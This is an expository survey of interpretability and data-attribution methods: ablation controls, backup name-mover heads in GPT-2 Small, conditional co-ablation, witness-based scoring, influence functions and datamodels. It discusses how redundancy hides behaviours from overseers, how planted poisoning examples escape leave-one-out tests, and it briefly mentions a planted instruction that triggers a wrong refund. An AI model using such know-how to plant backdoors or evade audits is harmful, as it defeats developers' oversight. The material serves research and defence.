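Removing almost anything from a network can damage it, so an investigator needs to know how much damage a random removal of the same size would do. In the study of syntactic agreement, mean ablation of the units selected for their role in grammar reduced performance by 7.88% on average. Ablating random units reduced it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with the selection. The gap is much larger in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Zeroing five selected attention heads cut a model's performance on school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and replacing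 them with their means cut it by 36.3%. Ablating five random heads cut it by about 6%.

The random parts should resemble the selected ones. *Thought Anchors* (2025) took the same number of heads from each layer for its control, because the selected heads were concentrated in late layers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, matched both the number and the type of components, and defined a circuit's necessity as

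(accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removing the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 80%, random removal leaves 70% and removing the circuit leaves 30%, the necessity is 0.5. Most of the circuits that Li and Subramani built from attention heads and larger blocks passed this test. They then added a second control, removing the circuit for a different task. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits contained important components, but the model needs most of those components for every task.

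It also helps to measure something that the removal should not affect. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) identified heads that let a model take a shortcut based on names. Removing the top 80 also cut the model's accuracy on items with the original names to 41.9%, so those heads had functions beyond processing names.

Investigators can also check a result by trying several replacements. If a part matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the network probably depends on the part's constant output rather than on how that output varies with the input. Another check is to measure how unusual a replacement is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far each inserted activation is from the component's average, scaled by how much the component's activations usually vary, and flags any distance above 2. This threshold needs testing on ordinary runs, because normally distributed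 activations in d dimensions are typically about √d units from their average on this measure.

None of these checks can show which comparison the investigator should have made. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) recommends stating five things with any attribution: the score, what stays fixed, the output, how the model generates it and which features can receive credit. In one experiment, the words a model had already written received 29% of the credit for its next word, compared with 25% for the user's question. To learn which part of the question mattered, an investigator would first have to exclude the model's own words from receiving credit.

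Nguyen's list has no entry for the replacement value. The experiment used zeros, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes as meaningless to this kind of model. An auditor should add the entry before seeing any results, since it is otherwise easy to pick the replacement that gives the most striking effect. For the refund, the auditor might write that they will replace the planted instruction with a harmless sentence of the same length, leave the rest of the message unchanged, and compare how often the wrong refund goes out with each version.

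## Ablating components inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying the calculations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) explains that this is needed because developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Ablating components one at a time can give a badly wrong picture, because the rest of the network responds to the removal. This can happen even though an experimenter can rerun a network exactly, which should make ablation work well.

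Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. The network converts the final total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour.

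### The name movers and their backups

Much of what researchers know about backups comes from one circuit in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes the kind of sentence that Li and Janson later used. In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the answer should be "Mary". One way to get it is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one left.

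Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven groups, that carry out roughly these steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Other heads use this information to steer a group called the name movers away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

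When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that don't normally move the name to the output began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the backups make to the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The margin averaged 2.57 in the intact model. Setting the outputs of the three main name movers to zero lowered it by only 0.28, so an investigator might conclude that these heads supply about a tenth of the margin.

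Since every head adds to the same running total, Gong and colleagues could also calculate how much each group contributed directly to the margin.

| Heads | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution after removing the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The name movers had supplied most of the margin, but when they were ablated, other heads made up nearly all of the loss. The eight backup heads accounted for only about half of this. The rest came from heads that together had reduced the margin and now slightly increased it. Wang and colleagues had already found some heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, and speculated that this hedging reduces the penalty for the model's mistakes.

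Gong and colleagues then compared removing heads separately with removing them together.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from removing each head alone | Drop from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

This resembles the OR failure, except that the effects are a matter of degree. Removing either group alone reduces the margin only slightly, but removing both reduces it by more than twice the sum of the two separate reductions. Even then, about half of the margin remains and the model still scores the right name higher on 71% of the prompts, so the eleven heads do not fully explain the behavior.

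In another test, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. This makes the backups a witness, like the rock we hold fixed as missing the bottle. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so removing the name movers lowers the margin by 0.28 if the backups can respond and by about 0.85 if they can't. Someone who plans to delete the name movers needs the smaller number, because the backups will respond in the edited model too. The larger number better reflects how much the original run depended on the name movers.

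### How the rest of the network makes up the loss

Wang and colleagues found backups in one small model doing one task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the word the model ranks highest. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and recompute the later ones. If the later layers' outputs did not change, the two effects would be equal. If the later layers relied on the missing output, the total effect would be larger. They found that the direct effect was usually larger, and that the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

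In one example, the researchers ablated the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 began to contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads whenever it lost one, and they acknowledge that the network compensates only partially. They had expected to see the effect, if at all, in models trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards it for having backups. But this model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

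A network can also compensate for an ablation without backup components. McGrath and colleagues noticed that several MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the preferred word, and lowered it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this kind of mechanism anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 4 to a word's logit and a later component always subtracts half of what the head added, leaving 2. If we ablate the head, the later component has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 4. Half of the head's direct effect appears to have been repaired, although no other component took over the head's function.

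The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe is normalisation. Before computing the logits, the network divides the running total by its size. Suppose the total has 8 units in the direction of the right answer and 6 in an unrelated direction. Its size is √(8² + 6²) = 10, so the answer scores 8/10 = 0.8. Ablating a head that supplied 3.5 of the 8 units leaves 4.5 units and a size of √(4.5² + 6²) = 7.5, so the answer scores 4.5/7.5 = 0.6. If the network had still divided by 10, the score would have been 0.45, so rescaling hides 0.15 of the 0.35 loss.

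Gong and colleagues tested whether rescaling could explain why the backup name movers become more important when the name movers are removed. They repeated the ablations with the normalisation fixed at its original values. The backups' importance still rose by about 80% as much as before, so most of the change in these heads comes from their taking over the name movers' role, not from rescaling.

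The mechanism affects how to interpret a small ablation effect. If a backup took over, the ablated head may have contributed most of the result in the original run, and the ablation effect understates that contribution. In the anti-erasure example, the head's net contribution to the original run was 2, because the later component cancelled the rest, so the ablation effect is a better measure of it than the direct effect.

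### Why single ablations miss causes

Mueller argues that self-repair is part of a more general problem. Researchers often search for a circuit by ablating components one at a time and keeping those whose effect exceeds some threshold. Suppose either of two neurons alone can raise a third neuron's activation to 0.95, and together they raise it to 1. Ablating either one lowers the activation by only 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes both. Mueller expects redundancy like this to be common, because engineers can remove many of a trained network's connections, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance.

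Components with different roles can still be redundant on some inputs. One neuron might detect geographical terms and another political terms, and both might help the model predict the name of a country. On questions that contain both kinds of term, either neuron alone may be enough. Mueller recommends testing on diverse data because more varied questions would show that the neurons have different roles.

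Mueller argues that missing a few components can matter even in a search through a huge number of them, because the missing ones are not a random sample. Networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and a search that misses redundant components would then systematically hide those kinds. This could be serious for oversight, since a behaviour that many components support is also likely to be hard to remove.

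Another objection is that the puzzles about rocks and bottles concern events that either happen or don't, whereas effects in a network come in degrees. Mueller agrees that this makes partial causes easier to handle. But a component's effect can still be too small to notice when others do nearly the same thing, as with the two neurons. Researchers also tend to turn the degrees back into a yes or no by applying a threshold to decide what belongs in the circuit.

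According to Mueller, a simple ablation in cases of preemption finds the primary cause and misses only the backup. That is true only if the backup is an imperfect substitute. If it is a perfect one, as with Suzy and Billy, removing either cause alone doesn't change the outcome, so the ablation misses both.

Mueller also conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The known examples were cases of preemption. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so ablating any one of them has a visible effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues reported in language models a year later come closer, but they typically join backup paths, and a backup that becomes active only when another path fails is also a case of preemption. To establish overdetermination, a researcher would have to show that two paths were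 both fully active in the same run and that each was sufficient without the other. The name circuit doesn't qualify, because the backups contributed much less than the name movers until the name movers were ablated.

A search can also miss causes because it measures only the final output. Mueller's example is a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a very small language model. The original search found a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of the model's answer. This revealed a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences.

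Testing every combination of heads would find all the redundant ones, but even GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and therefore more than 10^43 combinations. Researchers have proposed several methods that require less computation.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues use a toy network to show how noising and denoising distinguish the three types of gate. B1 is on only if A1 and A2 are both on, B2 is on if either A3 or A4 is on, and the output is C = B1 + B2. When all four inputs are on, C = 2.

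1. Start with everything on and switch off one part at a time. Losing A1 or A2 lowers C to 1, but losing A3 or A4 changes nothing.
2. Start with everything off and switch on one part at a time. A3 or A4 raises C to 1, but A1 or A2 changes nothing.
3. Compare the results. A1 and A2 appear only in the first test, so they form an AND gate. A3 and A4 appear only in the second, so they form an OR gate. The connections from B1 and B2 to C pass both tests, so they form an ADDER.

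This takes about twice as many runs as an ordinary search, however many parts there are. It also shows that explaining a behaviour and disabling it can require different parts. The smallest set of A's that reproduces the full output is A1, A2 and one of A3 or A4. But if an overseer finds A1, A2 and A3 and deletes them, A4 keeps C at 1. The overseer must delete A3, A4 and one of A1 or A2 to bring C to 0. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one connection from each OR gate, while a circuit whose removal stops the behaviour needs all of them.

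The result shows that fast approximations of ablation can miss components. These approximations estimate the effect of an ablation from the slope of the output, which is how much the output would change if a component changed slightly. When A3 and A4 are both on, the slope is zero for each, so a noising search that relies on slopes finds neither.

Denoising can miss dormant backups because it copies what a component did in the intact run. One of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small contributed 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after Gong and colleagues removed the name movers. Copying the head's intact output into a corrupted run would insert only its weak contribution, so an investigator could easily overlook it. To see what a dormant backup can do, an investigator has to create the failure that activates it.

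### Removing the main heads first

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set S of components that the investigator already believes to be important. It then looks for other components that matter more once S is gone. For each candidate u:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and record the change in the logits, δ(u).
2. Ablate everything in S, and use the result as a new starting point.
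3. Ablate u as well, and record the further change, δ(u | S).
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

E measures how much a change in the logits matters to the model's predictions. It is the variance of the change across all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities in the intact model and averaged over the prompts. E is 0 when every logit changes by the same amount, because that doesn't change the probabilities.

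A backup should score high because it does little in step 1 and a lot in step 3. A component that is equally important in both steps scores 0, as does one that never matters. If S has only one member, δ(u | S) − δ(u) is the interaction term for the two components with its sign reversed. If S has more members, the difference includes every interaction between u and any combination of them, without the investigator testing each combination separately.

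Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are impossible to identify from separate measurements of each component in the intact model. Let q be 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it isn't. Let b be the activation of a backup and n the activation of an irrelevant component, both equal to 1, and let the output be

q + (1 − q) × b

While q = 1, the output is 1 whatever happens to b or n. The two components have the same activation, and both have a slope of 0 and an ablation effect of 0, so any score based on those measurements ranks them equally. When we remove the primary component, q becomes 0 and the output becomes b. Ablating the backup now lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

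To test the method, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 Small. They scored each ranking by its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranks above a randomly chosen other head, and which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
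| Best slope-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation after removing the wrong three heads | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random trios and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these trios did not expose the backups, so the method depends on removing the right heads, not just on disturbing the network. The method still works with an incomplete list, since removing a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including four unrelated heads in S lowered the AUC to 0.74.

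The ranking is less useful for producing a short list than its AUC of 0.941 suggests, because only four of the eight backup heads were among its top eight. A much simpler method, ranking heads by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the name movers, gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers measurements of each component separately and not correlations between components.

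Gong and colleagues argue that their method, conditional co-ablation, is still better at finding heads that do the same job as the known backups. They removed the name movers together with the top eight heads from each ranking, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the known backups. The margins differed by an average of 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.79 for the correlation method, and 1.24 for eight random heads. They call 0.99 a close match, which seems generous given the result for random heads, although their method came much closer than random heads did on the model's overall predictions.

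There is less evidence from other models, where nobody has a list of known backups. Gong and colleagues tested eight such models on repeated sequences of words, removing the main heads for the task along with ten more that their method selected. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But the average advantage over random heads was 6.70-fold, slightly below the 6.86-fold for the slope-based method that had scored 0.665 on GPT-2 Small. Their method's large advantage in the name circuit may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

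### Holding the backups still

Conditional co-ablation needs a list of primary components to begin with. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, avoid this by using witnesses. They choose a set of components M to test and a set of later components W to hold fixed. The effect is

Y(M original, W original) − Y(M replaced, W original)

where Y is the margin and the replacement values come from a slightly altered prompt. Components outside both sets respond as usual. Because an investigator rarely knows which witnesses to use, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect over many random choices of M and W. They call the result a witness-integrated set effect.

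When the researchers scored GPT-2 Small's name circuit without witnesses, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, so an investigator would have concluded that the backups were the main cause. With witnesses, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Holding later components fixed restored the name movers as the main cause, as it did for Suzy's throw.

Sampling enough sets is too slow for large models, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, a program that learns which sets are worth testing. It begins with large random sets of heads, becomes more likely to draw heads whose sets have large effects, and gradually shrinks the sets until it can rank individual heads. They tried it on five tasks in each of three models.

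Witnesses helped much less here than the example suggests. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed worsened the rankings on every measure in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved one measure and worsened two. The default settings for all three models use no witnesses. Testing heads in sets of decreasing size helped more, improving every measure in every model.

Part of the explanation is that the two techniques overlap. If a name mover and its backup are both in M, neither can compensate for the other, so a witness adds little. The choice of measure probably matters too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues judged the rankings by removing or keeping the chosen heads while all the others were free to change in response. If the aim is to find heads whose removal will stop the behaviour, a name mover with a good backup should rank low, even if it contributed most to the behaviour in the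 original run. Witnesses are designed instead to find the heads that produced the behaviour in that run.

### Why the numbers don't transfer between papers

The 0.28 that Gong and colleagues measured for removing the name movers is not directly comparable with the 0.14 from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Both figures describe the same circuit in the same model, but the experiments removed different information. Gong and colleagues set the heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used values from a matched sentence in which a third name replaces the second "John". Wang and colleagues used an average over sentences with three unrelated names.

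The intact margins also differ. Wang and colleagues, who used 15 sentence templates, reported 3.56, and Gong and colleagues, whose main experiment used one template, reported 2.57. A drop of 0.28 would be a smaller share of the first margin than of the second.

Even within one study, the replacement value can change how well a method seems to work. When Gong and colleagues replaced heads with their means instead of zeros, the AUC for ablating each head in the intact model rose from 0.603 to 0.753. The AUC for conditional co-ablation varied less, staying between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement.

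We cannot decide which method is better by comparing an AUC of 0.941 with a lead of 1.16 to 0.60, because the AUC measures the ranking of 141 heads and the other figures are changes in logits. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same prompts with the same replacement values, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not include conditional co-ablation in their comparison.

### Damage to other tasks

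Removing a circuit may stop a behaviour only because the model needs those components for almost everything, as Li and Subramani found when they removed circuits for the wrong task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues turn this concern into a score. They first measure "kill", the share of the task's performance that disappears when they replace the circuit's heads:

kill = (intact margin − margin without the circuit) / (intact margin − margin without any of the heads)

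They then subtract the average damage to the model's other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

Suppose removing a circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on its own task, and 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The negative value counts as 0, so that an improvement on one task can't make up for damage to another. The average damage to the other four tasks is 0.15, so the net score is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75.

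The kill and net scores can differ sharply. In Qwen3-1.7B, one slope-based method matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It selected many of the same heads for different tasks. An overseer who used only the kill score could disable a dangerous behaviour but damage the model's ordinary abilities even more.

With its default settings, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for kill and 0.48 for net. Replacing one head at a time, which ignores interactions, scored 0.64 and 0.47. JuntaLearner's net score rose to 0.54 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues picked the best settings for each task, but choosing settings by their results favours the method. Its clearest practical advantage is speed on the largest model, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for testing every head. On average across tasks, accounting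 for interactions has so far improved the ranking of heads very little, despite the large reversal in the name circuit.

### A circuit with less room for a backup

Some behaviours may have no strong backup. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models determine whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. That circuit used 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other three models.

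Punzo and colleagues report that these circuits are necessary as well as sufficient, and that removing randomly chosen connections did not do comparable damage. The circuits' necessity is evidence against a strong backup elsewhere in the model, which would have preserved the behaviour when the circuit was removed. It doesn't rule out backups inside the circuit, and a circuit with a tenth of a model's connections is large enough to contain them. The circuits also transferred unevenly to related tasks, so a model may rely on other components when a different kind of sentence requires the same distinction.

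## Removing training examples

When a language model states a falsehood or obeys a request it should refuse, its developers may want to know which training data caused this. The reference procedure is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the new model with the original. The leave-one-out effect is the difference between the two models on some measurement, such as their loss on one query. The procedure can miss causes because other documents often have the same effect on the model as the deleted one.

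### Estimating a deletion without retraining

Testing every example in a dataset of 3.8 million would take 3.8 million extra training runs. Researchers often use influence functions instead, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to machine learning in 2017. Rather than deleting an example, imagine slightly lowering its weight in training. The best parameters move slightly in response, and the formula extrapolates from that small movement to a full deletion:

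influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here the gradient g(z) lists how much the loss on training example z would change with a small change in each parameter, and g(q) does the same for the query q. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the query's loss after deleting z.

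For example, suppose we fit a single number to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising half the average squared error. The best fit is the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, so the predicted change in the fitted number from removing it is −6/5 = −1.2. If we delete the 10 and refit, the number falls to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The estimate has the right sign but is slightly too small, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

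The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it. These assumptions hold for the mean but not for neural networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call them unrealistic in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. But they prove, under different assumptions, that the formula approximates a more direct calculation, which follows a small change in an example's weight through every step of a long training run.

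H is also too big to compute. For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, it would have about 1.5 × 10^16 entries. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) approximate H from compressed gradients, which let them score 3.8 million examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. Preparation took about 200 hours, and each batch of 1,000 queries then took 14 minutes.

### Copies, paraphrases and planted examples

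Suppose two documents state the same fact and either is enough for the model to learn it. The model will still learn the fact if one is deleted, but not if both are, as in the OR failure. A search for exact duplicates can miss such documents because they may word the fact differently. For example, an encyclopedia entry, an obituary and a quiz may all give the same person's birthplace.

More generally, suppose n documents teach something and the model needs at least t of them to learn it. If n is greater than t, every document has a leave-one-out effect of 0. If an attacker plants 250 examples when 100 would be enough, no single example passes the but-for test, and the developer would have to delete 151 of them before the behaviour disappeared.

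*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted 250 harmful examples among 4,750 harmless ones, and its method identified the harmful ones with nearly 100% precision without deleting any examples. This shows that the planted examples resembled the model's harmful answers in a way the method could detect, but not how many of them the model needed to produce those answers.

Influence functions can also underrate redundant documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the gradient of the usual training loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. This factor is 0.01 for the key word of a fact if the model predicts it with 99% confidence, but 0.8 for a filler word with a probability of 20%. Further copies of a fact tend to raise p, so each copy's score can shrink as the model learns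 the fact better. Slope-based searches for circuits miss both halves of an OR gate for a similar reason.

### When two runs on the same data disagree

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because training starts from random parameters and usually processes the data in random order. Suppose a model's error rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and deleting a document raises the rate by 0.1 points. The difference in error rate between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, 14 times the effect. Reducing the standard error of the estimated effect to 0.05 points, half the effect, would take 800 pairs of runs.

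Noise can also obscure the effect of deleting many examples. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for data attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 harmless conversations and 70 unsafe ones. The model gave fully harmful answers to 60.0% of the test prompts, compared with 56.0% for a model trained only on the harmless conversations. When they removed the 30 examples that one method rated most likely to be unsafe and retrained the model, the rate rose to 74.0%.

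A likely explanation is that training runs differed from each other by more than the 4-point effect of the unsafe examples. Jiao and colleagues averaged five rounds of answers, which reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not in its training. Poor detection doesn't explain the result, because the method ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly.

Li and colleagues controlled for noise more carefully when they checked LoRIF against real deletions. They trained GPT-2 Small on 1,024 Wikipedia passages and, before computing any scores, chose 50 passages at random to delete. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on everything and 50 models that were each missing one of the chosen passages, for 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed had the same initial parameters and data order. When they deleted a passage, they left its batch one short so that later batches did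 not shift.

They averaged the effects over the seeds and, for each of 487 queries, compared the ranking of the 50 deletions with LoRIF's predictions. The mean rank correlation was 0.3966 (95% interval 0.3847 to 0.4082), compared with 0.3648 (0.3529 to 0.3767) for LoGRA, an earlier method.

These predictions are better than guesses, but a correlation of 0.4 means that the predicted ranks account for only about 16% of the variation in the measured ranks. Some of the shortfall may be due to noise that remained after 50 seeds. The intervals reflect only the choice of queries, so a different set of 50 passages could change the results by more than the intervals suggest.

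The design follows Mlodozeniec and colleagues' view that a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, from which each training run draws one. The effect of deleting an example is then the change in the whole distribution, not only in its average. Suppose half of the models trained with an example give harmful answers 20% of the time and the other half never do, while every model trained without it gives them 10% of the time. The average is the same, but a developer who trains and releases one model faces a very different risk. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one example moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions much more variable. Ranking examples by average effect put a different one first.

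### Removing groups and random subsets

Joint ablation handles redundancy by removing redundant examples together. Retraining without each of N groups, such as all the images in one artistic style, requires training N + 1 models, including the full model. *GUDA* instead makes the full model unlearn each group, which is about 100 times faster on a small image dataset. But removing a group solves the redundancy problem only if the group contains every copy. If documents were grouped by website, two newspapers that printed the same story would be in different groups, and removing either one alone would have an effect of 0.

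Adding up the scores of a group's members takes less compute than retraining but ignores how they interact. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, note that adding scores counts near-duplicates repeatedly. They score a set by how much more uncertain the model would be about a query without it. To save time, they build the set one example at a time, crediting each new example with the uncertainty it removes beyond those already chosen. As with circuits, a set that is enough to explain a behaviour may be too small for its removal to erase that behaviour, because near-duplicates left out of the set remain in the training data.

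Li and colleagues tested group removal on the full training set of 232,585 passages, using ten queries. Deleting the quarter of the passages that LoRIF ranked highest for a query raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 13.1 on average. Deleting the lowest-ranked quarter reduced it by 4.2. Both deletions shortened training by the same amount, so the opposite effects must be due to which passages were removed.

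Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, use random subsets instead of chosen groups. The investigator trains a separate model on each of many subsets, then fits a linear formula that predicts the outcome based on which examples were included. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, gives each example its Shapley value, usually estimated from a sample of subsets.

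The table shows what each method would recover if there were no noise and any one copy of a fact were enough to teach it.

| Copies of the fact | Effect of deleting one copy | Effect of deleting all copies | Datamodel weight per copy, training on half the data | Datamodel weight per copy, training on a tenth | Data Shapley value per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
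| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.1 |

In a datamodel, a copy makes a difference only in runs where all the other copies are absent. With ten copies and half the data in each run, that happens in one run out of 512, so the weights are close to zero. Training on a tenth of the data raises the weights, but they then add up to 3.9, even though the total effect of removing all ten copies is only 1. The Shapley values always add up to 1, but they depend partly on models trained on almost no data, and a language model trained on three documents would be unlikely to answer any question.

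The same arithmetic affects the linear datamodeling score, a standard test of attribution methods. The test checks how well the sum of a method's scores predicts the behaviour of models trained on random subsets of the data. Li and colleagues used 100 random halves. Each half has a 1 in 1,024 chance of omitting all ten copies of a fact, so there is about a 90% chance that every half contains at least one copy and the test can't measure the effect of removing the fact. A method could do well on this test and still be useless for finding heavily repeated data.

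### Finding the right documents and changing the model

Yu and colleagues tested redundancy directly by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value. They varied the number of documents that taught each fact from 1 to 50 and measured recall, the share of those documents that each method ranked at the top. As the number of documents rose, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a well-known gradient-based method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions that takes more computation. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly 0, regardless of how many documents taught the fact.

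Yu and colleagues found that the methods averaged a few informative words with many uninformative ones. They removed the 1 − p factor from the gradients and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring words. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these changes raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00.

The benchmark behind these results counts every document that states a fact as a correct answer. If 50 documents state the fact, deleting one would probably have almost no effect, so a method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly could score very badly. The benchmark is closer to the NESS test, since it rewards finding documents that could have taught the model the fact, whether or not the model would have learned it without them.

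Yu and colleagues therefore also removed the top-ranked documents from an existing benchmark and retrained the model with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, dropping the 1 − p factor increased the resulting loss of accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC.

Jiao and colleagues show that tests of finding responsible training examples and tests of removing them can give very different results. In half of the training examples about certain entities, they replaced the correct answer with a false one, such as Canada instead of Italy. They selected new questions that the fine-tuned model consistently answered with the false entity, removed the ten highest-ranked training examples for each entity, and retrained the model.

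| Ranking method, Llama 3.1 8B | Relevant examples found in the top 50 | False answers after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of gradients | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 62.5% | 20.2% |
| Keyword search | 31.3% | 27.3% |

The first two methods were equally good at finding relevant examples, but removing their top-ranked examples had very different effects. The comparison with the original model is less informative because Jiao and colleagues chose questions that the original model always got wrong. Some of the improvement might have appeared after retraining on the same data without removing any examples.

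In another test, keyword search found 78.0% of the documents supporting a set of true facts, while LESS, a gradient-based method, found 17.4%. But the model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly after keyword search's top ten documents were removed, and only 36.7% after LESS's top ten were removed. Removing the documents that state a fact most plainly therefore does not always reduce accuracy the most.

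### Tracing a real fault to its data

Tests with planted errors have known answers, but developers usually have to explain unplanned faults. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines one such fault in Tülu 3, a language model whose developers have released all its training data. If asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model may reply that he did not invent it.

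Murray and colleagues traced the fault to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that trains the model to challenge users' mistakes. About 250 of the prompts ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training responses correct the error. These prompts are less than 0.03% of the 940,000 fine-tuning examples, but the model had apparently learned to reject any question in that form.

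They then trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the examples made the models less likely to reject true facts, as did keeping them and adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Leaving out the whole dataset of 11,000 prompts also lowered the overall rejection rate, so the 250 examples were not the only source of the behaviour. The experiments did not repeat the later reinforcement learning stage, which can strengthen or weaken such behaviour.

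All 250 responses were correct. As a group they pass the but-for test, but the fault was that the dataset had too few examples of the opposite kind. Attribution methods can only rank examples in the dataset, so an investigator who relies on the ranking alone may delete useful data when it would be better to add the missing examples.

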